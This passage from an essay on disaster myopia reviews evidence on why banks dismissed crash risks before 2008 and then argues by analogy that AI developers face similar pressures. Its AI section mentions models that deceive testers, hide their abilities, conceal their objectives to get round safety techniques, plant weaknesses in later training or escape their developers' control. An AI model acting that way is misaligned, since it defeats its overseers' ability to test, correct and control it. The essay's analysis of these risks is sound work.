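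For these reasons, the four cases cannot show how often firms dismiss real dangers or how often a dismissal ends badly. They can support narrower conclusions, one of which is that people inside an organisation can know enough to foresee a failure without that changing what the organisation does. A single well-documented case is enough to establish this, and to show that some organisations are ruined by dangers their own people had thought of.

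Some of the faults also don't depend on the outcome. Lehman's stress tests would still have left out most of its risk if property prices had recovered in 2008, and QinetiQ would still have approved reports it had not read if XV230 had landed safely. An auditor could have found both faults beforehand and would have been right to object. The judgements at MF Global and TEPCO are different, because whether they were mistakes depends on probabilities that nobody has established since.

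MF Global nearly became one of the cases that nobody investigates. The government bonds it held were all due to mature before 2013, and if its lenders had kept lending for another fourteen months, the governments would probably have repaid it in full. The firm would have taken its profit and treated Roseman's scenarios as a false alarm, and Congress would have had no reason to ask him about them.

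## Is the cause misjudgement or incentive?

The MF Global directors who called Roseman's scenarios implausible may well have meant it, but no inquiry could observe what they believed. Economists have therefore studied things they can measure: what bankers did with their own money, what outsiders paid for bank shares, and how lenders' judgements change when their pay does. Almost all of this work is about banks. Guttentag and Herring admitted that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia, but some behaviour fits one explanation much better than the other.

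A manager who dismisses a real danger may have made an honest mistake, or may know about the danger and conceal it, like the manager in the pay example who earned 2.77 by keeping quiet. Bénabou's model describes a case in between, in which the manager sincerely holds a convenient belief but would give it up if it did enough harm.

| | Honest mistake | Concealment | Convenient belief |
|---|---|---|---|
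| Managers' own money | Exposed to the danger | Kept away from it | Exposed to the danger |
| Outsiders with no bonus at stake | Make the same mistake | See the danger, unless managers hide it | May judge better than the managers |
| Managers' judgement when their pay changes | Stays the same | Stays the same, though their reports change | Changes |

Anyone who studies managers' own money can therefore catch concealment, but cannot tell an honest mistake from a convenient belief.

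### The houses they bought

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds backed by the repayments, a business called securitisation. The people who priced these bonds should have been the most likely to see that American house prices were about to collapse. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked whether those people had protected themselves as homeowners.

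They took 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice-presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the industry's main conference in early 2006, deliberately including extra people from the firms most closely associated with the crisis. For comparison, they used 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. They then searched public records for the homes these 1,200 people bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent.

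A manager who expected the fall in prices could have sold a home before it or, more easily, avoided buying another. In 2005, near the top of the market, the managers sold less and bought more than either of the other groups.

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without buying another | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a dearer home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

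After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found a difference in purchases between managers and analysts of 6.8 per 100, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between managers and lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance.

The managers also made worse trades. All three groups would have done better not to buy or sell any homes after 2000, but trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Within the securitisation business, people who sold mortgage bonds did about 6 points worse than people who bought them. One would expect the opposite if the sellers had seen the crash coming and were passing the losses on to their customers.

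The managers might also have protected themselves in less obvious ways. A homeowner who fears a crash can borrow a larger share of the price, so that the lender bears more of the loss, or buy in a state where the lender cannot pursue the borrower's other assets. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers did either. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though such bets were expensive and hard to arrange.

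People also buy houses to live in. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" and pointed out that some people who bet against housing, including the founder of the hedge fund Magnetar, had bought big homes. But analysts and lawyers like big houses too, so a taste for them doesn't explain why the securitisation managers bought more.

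Rising incomes might explain why the managers bought homes. Among those who bought, average income was 37 per cent higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003 for the managers, and 16 per cent higher for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that managers who expected a crash would have known that their bonuses wouldn't last, and would have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price of the managers' homes rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. The managers then sold many of these homes in 2007–2009, which suggests they had expected to keep earning as much. The income figures come from mortgage applications and are rough.

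However, the average could hide a few managers who foresaw the crash. If one manager in ten had foreseen it and bought nothing, while the rest bought at the rate in the table, the rate for the whole group would have been 10.9 per 100 instead of 12.1, still well above the analysts' 7.0. The study is good evidence that most of these managers didn't foresee the crash, but it could not detect a few who did. A few people may be enough for a firm to identify a failure path and then dismiss it, since a small team can find it and a handful of directors can decide to ignore it.

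The managers could also have known that particular bonds were bad, and even sold them, without expecting house prices to fall across the country or foreseeing how much damage the bonds would do to the firm. Lawyers suing the banks later found emails in which staff called mortgage securities garbage. Cheng and colleagues note that these emails mostly came from people who put such securities together, not from top executives.

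Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG seems to have been wrong in this larger way. In August 2007 he told investors he could not see a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason" in which the company lost a dollar on its mortgage deals. By February 2009, according to Haldane, AIG had lost more than $60 billion on contracts that insured other investors against default.

In *What the Bankers Knew*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Ing-Haw Cheng suggested asking whether the bankers "got caught up in the hype of the bubble". If they did, they might have made an honest mistake or believed what was convenient. He and his colleagues say in their paper that badly designed pay could itself have caused the managers' optimism, and that their tests do not distinguish between reasons for it.

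### Outsiders who made the same mistake

Bank shareholders are a useful comparison because they lose heavily in a crash and earn no bonuses for optimism. Depositors have much less reason to worry. In the United States, 39 per cent of banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but depositors lost only 2.7 per cent of the money in the banking system.

When shareholders see that a crash has become more likely, they should pay less for bank shares. Suppose a share will be worth 110 in three years, or 30 if there is a crash. If the chance of a crash is 10 per cent, the share's average value will be 102, and an investor who wants a return of 6 per cent over the three years will pay about 96. If the chance rises to 30 per cent, the average falls to 86 and the same investor should pay only 81. An investor who still pays 96 will lose about 10 per cent on average. Low average returns after a dangerous period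 are therefore a sign that investors had missed the danger.

Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, looked for this sign in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. They measured how fast bank lending to households and firms had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years. Faster growth made a crash in bank shares more likely and lowered their average return. After the largest booms, roughly the top 5 per cent, bank shares returned 37.3 per cent less than a safe investment over the next three years.

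An unusual appetite for risk could lead investors to accept a small reward for holding bank shares, but it could hardly make them accept a large expected loss. A government rescue doesn't explain the result either, because shareholders who correctly counted on one could have paid more for their shares and still broken even.

Baron and Xiong predicted the losses from the total amount of lending in each country, which was hardly a secret. This counts against the concealment story, in which bank managers hid the danger from their shareholders. Investors in the 1920s could not have looked up the ratio of lending to the size of the economy, because nobody yet published such figures. But the result also holds for 1950–2003, when investors could have looked it up, and that period excludes both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

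Large booms are rare, and one boom often affects several countries at once, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Baron and Xiong grouped the observations into 19 separate historical episodes and still found losses. Nineteen is a decent sample for events this rare, but not a large one by the standards of most other fields.

They conclude that bankers who took these risks were not acting against their shareholders' will, and that the shareholders may even have encouraged them. This counts against the view that directors only need to represent the owners more faithfully. It also means that a stable share price is poor evidence that a bank is safe.

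Supervisors had no bonuses at stake, yet some of them relied on the same calm period as the banks. In his speech on stress tests, Haldane said that the tests the authorities required had given too much weight to 1998 to 2007. A 1-in-25-year fall in output was 3.8 per cent in the long-run data, nearly three times the 1.4 per cent that banks could take from recent data. The economy's usual variation from year to year differed even more between the two sets of data.

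| Standard deviation, percentage points | 1998–2007 | Full record since 1857 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Growth in earnings | 0.5 | 6.4 |

A 3.8 per cent fall in output would be about eleven standard deviations from normal if judged by the calm decade, when growth averaged 2.9 per cent a year. Anyone who took that literally would dismiss such a fall as impossible. The same fall is only about two standard deviations from normal if judged by the full record, over which growth averaged 2.0 per cent. Output fell by more than 4 per cent in 2009.

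Haldane also worked out how this would affect the price of insurance against a fall in British shares. A seller who relied on the calm decade would have charged about 45 per cent too little for a contract that paid out on any fall, and about 90 per cent too little for one that paid out only if shares lost half their value. The underpricing was greater for the more extreme event, as disaster myopia would predict.

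This comparison assumes that the long record was the right guide. That record includes two world wars and much monetary history that no longer applied, and a sensible modeller in 2006 could have argued for excluding much of it. Haldane shows how large an error the short record could produce, but not why banks used it. He blames both disaster myopia and misaligned incentives, but doesn't try to measure how much each contributed.

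### A direct test that measures something else

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tested directly for disaster myopia using data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009, and concluded that it was present in the crisis. On their measure, banks took more risk from the middle of the decade until 2007, then less in 2008 and 2009. A bank's risk-taking in one year strongly predicted its risk-taking in the next, and banks took more risk when the economy was growing and share prices were steady.

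One would expect that pattern if bankers gradually forgot about disasters. But bankers who knew the danger and were profiting from it would presumably also have taken more risk in the boom and stopped when the crisis began. Cornand and Gimet had no data on what anyone believed.

Their measure of risk is also questionable. They divided a bank's liquid assets, such as cash, by its long-term debts, and treated a higher ratio as riskier. Suppose the invented bank from the first section has 10 in cash and owes 90, of which 30 is long-term. Its ratio is 10/30, or 0.33. If it replaces 10 of the long-term debt with overnight borrowing, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the bank becomes more fragile. But the ratio also rises to 0.5 if the bank keeps its debts the same and raises its cash to 15, which makes it safer.

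Even a perfect measure would not have settled whether the cause was misjudgement or incentive, because Cornand and Gimet define disaster myopia broadly. In their conclusion, they list incentives among the mechanisms that produce it, alongside competition and psychology. Evidence that incentives made banks underestimate risk would therefore count in favour of disaster myopia.

### What the executives took home

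James Cayne, chief executive of Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak and sold them for $61 million. Richard Fuld of Lehman lost $931 million on his shares. Many commentators concluded that the two men must have believed in their strategies. *Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) calls this account, in which the executives lost their wealth along with their firms, the "standard narrative".

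In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up how much the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers had cashed out between 2000 and 2008.

| Top five executives together, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | Over $300m | Over $150m |
| Sales of shares and options | About $1.1bn | About $850m |
| Total taken out | About $1.4bn | About $1bn |
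| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800m | About $600m |

The firms did not reclaim any of the bonuses. The executives therefore made a large net gain over the whole period, while anyone who held the shares throughout lost most of their investment.

An executive can profit from a dangerous strategy without knowing when it will fail. Suppose an executive holds shares worth 100 that gain 20 every year, and sells the gain each time. If the firm collapses after seven years, the executive loses the remaining 100 but has 140 in cash, 40 more than at the start. Somebody who held the same shares and never sold has nothing. The executive has no reason to sell everything, because each further year without a collapse brings another 20. Keeping the shares is therefore weaker evidence that the executive believed the strategy was safe than it first appears.

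Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, and that losing money at the end is not enough to rule out its influence. They do not claim to have shown what motivated the executives. They accept that people who foresaw the collapse of 2008 would have sold all their shares, and that the decisions may have come from a failure to recognise the risk.

Two failed firms can't show whether pay made the difference, because other banks paid their executives in similar ways and survived. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared 95 American banks. They calculated how much money each chief executive, as of the end of 2006, stood to gain or lose from changes in the bank's share price. The usual remedy for bad incentives is to tie executives' wealth to that of shareholders. If that works, banks whose chief executives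 had more at stake should have done better in the crisis.

Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse, if anything, in 2007–2008. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more in options did no worse than others. The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, and chief executives as a group did not sell off their holdings in 2007 or 2008.

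Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks they expected shareholders to welcome and were surprised by the bad results. The evidence fits an honest mistake, but it would also fit self-serving denial, since in Bénabou's model people whose wealth is tied to one firm have more reason to deny bad news about it. The finding is mainly evidence against the simple explanation that managers enriched themselves at shareholders' expense because they had too little of their own wealth at stake.

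Incentives could still explain the risk-taking if managers and owners both gain from risks that creditors or the state partly bear. In that case, aligning a chief executive's interests more closely with those of shareholders would encourage the risk. But Baron and Xiong's results make it unlikely that shareholders were deliberately exploiting this arrangement, at least in the largest booms, because they lost so much.

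Economists still disagree about the role of executive pay. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) argue, against Fahlenbrach and Stulz, that managerial incentives were to blame. They disagree partly about which years to count. An executive who sold shares steadily from 2000 to 2006 can look reckless over the whole period but sincere over its last two years.

### When pay changes the judgement

An experiment can separate explanations that look the same in historical data, because the researcher decides how each participant is paid. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited loan officers from commercial banks in an emerging market to assess small-business loan applications. They compared three common pay schemes. The first paid officers for every loan they approved. The second paid for an approved loan only if the borrower repaid. The third paid more than the second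 for a repaid loan but penalised officers for a default.

Unsurprisingly, officers under the last scheme examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. More importantly, officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky when their incentives were permissive than when their pay depended on performance. Cole and colleagues found this even among professionals with many years of experience.

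An honest mistake should not depend on the pay scheme, because the application contains the same facts either way. Part of the change may come from extra effort, since an officer who loses money when a loan defaults reads more carefully and finds more problems. An officer may also record a low risk rating to justify an approval they privately doubt. The experiment therefore shows that pay changed the assessments that boards and supervisors eventually read, but it doesn't prove that pay changed what the officers believed.

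The response to pay did not depend on how optimistic, overconfident or risk-averse an officer was, so a bank could not avoid the problem just by choosing more pessimistic officers. Strong incentives also had less effect when pay was deferred. This complicates the idea that deferring bonuses will make people more careful, though a loan that may go bad within a year or two is very different from a shock that comes once in a generation.

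If incentives inside a bank push its estimates down, someone with different incentives and enough authority, most obviously the risk staff, might push them back up. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used information on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk functions to build an index of each function's strength and independence.

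Banks that scored high for the strength of their risk function in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government-agency backing, and their shares had a lower risk of extreme loss during the crisis. In a later version of the study, covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a stronger risk function in one year had a lower risk of extreme loss and a higher return on assets the next.

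A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous securities, in which case the officer would have had little to do with the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time and allowing for its size, profits, governance and chief executive's pay. That helps, but it cannot rule out the possibility that a board became more cautious and strengthened its risk function in the same year.

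The result also fits more than one explanation. Independent risk staff may win arguments against colleagues who would rather not know about the risks, or they may notice honest mistakes because they spend their time looking at losses. The result does suggest that disaster myopia is stronger in some parts of a bank than in others, because giving the risk staff more authority should have made little difference if everyone had shared the same mistaken belief.

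### Don't people exaggerate small risks?

Psychologists have a good reason to doubt the whole idea of disaster myopia. Many experiments have found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which would help to explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated how much weight people give to a loss with probability p:

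w(p) = p<sup>0.69</sup> / [p<sup>0.69</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>0.69</sup>]<sup>1/0.69</sup>.

The formula gives a 4 per cent chance of a loss a weight of 0.097. A banker who behaved like the people in the experiment would therefore treat that chance as nearly 10 per cent and be too cautious.

The people in those experiments read the probabilities, whereas bankers mostly learn about crises by living through years with and without them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of their 100 participants read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted.

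In one problem, people chose between losing 3 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse because it loses 3.2 on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64 per cent of those who read a description of the options, but only 28 per cent of those who learned about them by pressing buttons. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people give rare events too much weight when they are told about them and too little when they learn about them from experience.

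Much of this comes from small samples. Participants typically pressed each button seven or eight times. A person who presses the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss (0.9<sup>7</sup>). The same arithmetic applies to a career. With a 4 per cent yearly chance of a shock, a banker should expect 1.2 shocks in thirty years, but 66 per cent of such careers contain one shock or none. Most people will therefore see fewer shocks than the true rate implies, while a minority will see more.

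In the laboratory, each participant gets a separate sample, so the errors partly cancel out across the group. But bankers in the same country live through the same years. If those years are quiet, nearly everyone in the industry will underestimate the danger, and a bank cannot correct its mistake by asking the others.

Later researchers have largely confirmed the gap. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when people had seen each outcome about as often as its probability implied. The size of the gap also depended on the kind of choice, such as whether one option was safe.

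A board that considers a failure scenario has both a description and its own experience. Lejarraga and Gonzalez studied this combination in *Effects of Feedback and Complexity on Repeated Decisions from Description* (2011). People who had a full description of the gambles and also saw the result of each choice behaved much like people who saw only the results, so they seem to have stopped using the description. Directors who read a frightening scenario once a year and see good results every month may similarly disregard the scenario, although nobody has run this experiment on directors.

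A scenario described only as "severe but plausible" also has no stated probability for directors to overweight, so they must estimate one themselves, probably from experience.

People sometimes overestimate the risk of disaster, however. In an experiment reported in emlyon business school's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*, participants learned how often economic disasters had happened in the past. Both experts and laypeople had been too pessimistic, and they then lowered their estimates and put more money into a risky investment.

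This contradicts any claim that people always underestimate disasters, but the availability heuristic could explain it. The experiment took place after the Covid-19 recession, when everybody could easily remember a disaster. In Cornand and Gimet's account of disaster myopia, people's estimates rise above the true probability just after a crisis and then fall below it. Bhojraj and colleagues found an overreaction in banks' loan-loss forecasts that fits the same pattern.

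Errors in both directions look more like misjudgement than self-interest, because a bank that only wanted to look safe would underestimate its losses every year. But this is not conclusive, because a manager whose results are already terrible may gain by announcing every possible loss at once, so that the next year looks better.

### How far the causes come apart

There is fairly strong evidence that most people in the mortgage business were not hiding a crash they expected. They bought houses, their chief executives kept their shares, and outside investors lost money alongside them. These facts concern whether people expected a general collapse, and are weaker evidence of what an individual manager knew about a particular bond or a firm's supply of cash.

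Honest mistakes and convenient beliefs are hard to tell apart. The experiment on loan officers is the best evidence that pay affects risk assessments, while the behaviour of shareholders and supervisors shows that people can miss a danger without a banker's bonus. Both causes therefore seem to be real. Nobody has measured how much each led firms to dismiss failure scenarios before 2008, and an outsider cannot use the studies to determine which one influenced a given board.

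The distinction matters because a longer record or a better model should correct an honest mistake, but someone who holds a convenient belief has a reason to find fault with both. A director may also reject a model because it is poor, so one rejection proves little. It would be stronger evidence of a convenient belief if a board applied strict standards to alarming models but accepted reassuring ones without much checking.

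Some of these findings apply outside banking better than others. Baron and Xiong relied on data from 20 countries over most of a century, and on bank shares that trade daily. No comparable record exists for reactor meltdowns or lost aircraft, and unlisted firms have no share price to study. The implicit guarantee is also unusually strong in banking.

Researchers could look for the effect of pay on judgement wherever somebody assesses a risk and also gains from going ahead. Lenders are probably not the only people prone to it, but an experiment on small-business loans can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Learning from small samples should cause more trouble where disasters are rarer. A banker with thirty years' experience has probably seen at least one crisis, but an engineer at a nuclear plant has almost certainly never seen a meltdown there. In an industry too young to have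 had a disaster, people have only descriptions of one to weigh against their experience.

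## Would the same pressures act on AI developers?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, work in an industry that has not yet had a disaster. Every few months they release stronger models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think a future model could cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used it to make a weapon, or if it pursued goals its developer never intended and escaped control.

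The case that AI developers are prone to disaster myopia is an argument by analogy. The evidence about them comes mostly from company documents, press reports and public statements, and none of it is as revealing as the homes that mortgage managers bought before 2008. Trout (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which examines AI developers for the biases and bad incentives that economists have found in other firms facing rare disasters. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not pay for the research.) Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI development with nuclear power in *Catastrophic Liability*. They warn against the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge that two researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on accidents in other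 fields of engineering and names hubris and incentives as reasons organisations conceal risks.

Most of the conditions that encouraged disaster myopia in banks have a counterpart at AI developers. The evidence that these conditions exist is better than the evidence that they distort anyone's judgement.

| Condition | Documented at AI developers | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster to recall | No catastrophe so far, and models that keep changing | Staff put the probability too low |
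| Competition penalises caution | Companies say they cannot slow down alone | The pressure affects their risk estimates |
| Belief in a quick exit | Companies can withdraw a model or pause | They count on doing so in time |
| Others bear the loss | Harm could exceed all available insurance | Companies take more risk as a result |
| Pay and job mobility | Staff hold shares and move between rivals | Shares and careers affect what staff believe or report |
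| Identity tied to past decisions | Founders set out to build AI more responsibly than others | They discount evidence that they have failed |

### A record with no disasters in it

Trout observes that older firms tend to manage rare dangers better if their industry has already seen a catastrophe. American nuclear operators set up a shared safety body only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. AI developers have had no such accident, whereas bankers in the 1970s could look up the defaults of the 1930s.

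Safe experience with one model is also weak evidence about the next if the next can do more. Suppose a developer has released six models without a catastrophe, and that the risk of a catastrophe was 0.1 per cent for the first model and doubled with each release. The developer had a 94 per cent chance of getting this far, and its seventh model carries a 6.4 per cent risk. If the risk had stayed at 0.1 per cent, the chance of the same record would have been 99 per cent. The record therefore barely helps to distinguish a steady risk from one that doubles with each release.

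AI developers have one advantage over bankers, who could not stage a small debt crisis to see what happened. Developers can test a model before selling it and try to provoke it into misbehaving. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that this will be enough. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and that people have kept discovering new abilities in models many months after release. A model that can deceive its testers could also hide its abilities.

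Anthropic told investors something similar in the October 2026 prospectus for its share listing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how far the models shared its aims "may decline as a result". Banks did not have the problem of borrowers learning to read their records and so making them less reliable.

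### Slowing down alone

Competition is the best documented of these conditions, because developers have described it themselves. Anthropic introduced its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. The research group GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down on its own without regulation.

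In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company still promises to delay models powerful enough to automate AI research if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its rivals with such models can make that case and Anthropic has not matched their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to hurry would be greatest. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

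A long delay would be expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic would need nearly twelve years to bring in $800 billion. According to Mowshowitz, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

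Competition does reward some kinds of care. Trout notes that a chatbot that makes things up loses customers, so developers have good reason to fix it. But customers cannot see that a developer has made a rare catastrophe less likely, just as a bank's borrowers saw only the interest rate. Trout sees signs of neglect in press reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, and in OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. All this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier.

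Competitive pressure can keep a developer in the race even if it doesn't underestimate the danger. Suppose five developers are racing, with a 10 per cent chance that one of them will cause human extinction, and that the chance would fall to 9 per cent if one dropped out. With eight billion people alive, dropping out would save 80 million lives on average, but the developer would give up its whole business and almost all the benefit would go to strangers. If it also believes that careful developers make the race safer, as Anthropic does, it may conclude that dropping out would raise the risk. That conclusion could be correct, but it depends on a judgement about rivals that is in the company's own interest.

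A developer's willingness to accept a slowdown that applied to everyone may be a sign of sincerity. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from one, provided its global peers agreed and it could be enforced. Anthropic published the suggestion at an inconvenient time, days after filing confidentially to go public. Still, the company gives up nothing until its rivals accept.

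Good intentions alone would not solve the problem. When several developers act independently, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. Trout discusses this problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

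### Stopping in time

Banks in the 1970s expected to withdraw from a country before it defaulted. An AI developer might similarly expect to patch a model, withdraw it or pause development once the danger became clear. Trout sums up AI developers' apparent approach to catastrophic risks as "we'll deal with it when we get there".

Withdrawing a model is easier in some ways than calling in a loan. Most customers reach the leading American models over the internet, so the developer can cut them off. The government can also force it to do so, and Roytburg (2026) presented this as a risk for investors in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October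 2026).

But cutting off customers does nothing about a stolen copy of a model or a weapon already designed. It also comes too late if the trouble starts inside the company. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Kierans and colleagues worry that a model used internally might establish itself outside the company's systems without any regulator noticing. Häggström points out that even testing has this problem, because testers must use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

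The banks' fallacy of composition has a counterpart among AI developers. If five developers sell models with the same dangerous ability, any one of them can withdraw its model quickly, but the danger remains until all five have done so. The first to withdraw also loses customers.

Citibank told its shareholders that short-term loans let it adjust its exposure in time. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that its models might operate outside its control, so it doesn't share the banks' confidence, at least in its disclosures. The banks' belief that they could exit quickly is therefore one of the weaker parts of the analogy with AI developers.

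### Who would bear the loss

When a bank fails, its owners lose their capital and other people bear the remaining losses. A catastrophe caused by AI could leave others with much larger losses. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warned that covering one might be beyond the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

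Trout had previously argued that developers' inability to pay was the main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other pressures mattered more. Companies as large as Google and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion. In 2025 Trout thought a claim of that size might bankrupt Anthropic, but by October 2026 the company had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. This is only partly reassuring, because Trout chose $20 billion as the limit of what insurers would cover, and a model could do far more harm.

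The owners would also lose the business, which Bloomberg put at $965 billion. If a catastrophe destroyed the company and did $1 trillion of harm, the owners would lose nearly as much as the victims, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. That incentive weakens as the disaster grows, since the owners would lose less than a tenth as much as the victims if the harm reached $10 trillion, and nobody could sue them after an extinction.

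Trout also thinks developers may come to expect government help, because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security. The government could bail out a developer, or it could pay for emergency relief and so take on costs the developer had caused. The idea that any developer relies on such help is only a conjecture.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Chakravorti complains that it says little about the risks to everyone other than investors (*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, 2026). This is to be expected, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but they would bear the smaller part of the largest losses.

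### Shares, jobs and reputations

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, two months before he would have fully owned any of his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which implies that colleagues who stayed did. Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused both of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

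Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic then publicly supported some of what he had said. That doesn't fit the simple view that staff keep quiet to protect their shares. Nobody knows how much owning shares affects what staff believe, though the experiment on loan officers suggests that it could.

Short careers probably matter less in AI than in banking. Trout cites the sociologist John Downer's observation that managers hold their posts for only a few years, which makes it hard to hold them to account for very rare accidents. AI researchers can change employers easily, because California does not enforce contracts that stop people joining a rival. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. The shock in the pay example came once in twenty-five years, whereas some people in the industry expect the danger from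 AI within ten, so a founder who agrees with them cannot plan to have left by then.

Founders may have more trouble doubting their own past decisions. Häggström recounts how DeepMind set out to create superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Somebody who started a company to develop AI more responsibly would find it painful to conclude that its model was unsafe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that people in the industry may be blind to risks because they want to see their decisions as "the right thing to do". Guttentag and Herring said much the same about bankers in discussing cognitive dissonance.

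The founding stories of AI developers are well known, but their effect on judgement is a guess. They could make a company less likely to dismiss its own failure scenarios, because a company founded on worries about safety attracts people who share them, and some of those people will speak up.

### When everyone is exposed

The manager in the pay example could change jobs before the shock, and at worst would be out of work. An AI executive couldn't escape an extinction by changing jobs, and one who hides a fatal flaw may die from it along with everyone else. That seems to remove any reason to hide it.

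AI developers would share the danger of extinction, but that removes only part of their reason to dismiss it. Suppose an executive's silence adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, and the executive would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. If speaking up would cost $5 million in shares, the executive is still better off staying silent, because the $100,000 doesn't count the risk to the other eight billion people. An executive with children might pay far more, and few people would keep quiet about something they thought certain to kill them. Shared danger is therefore a good safeguard against large, obvious risks but not against those that look small.

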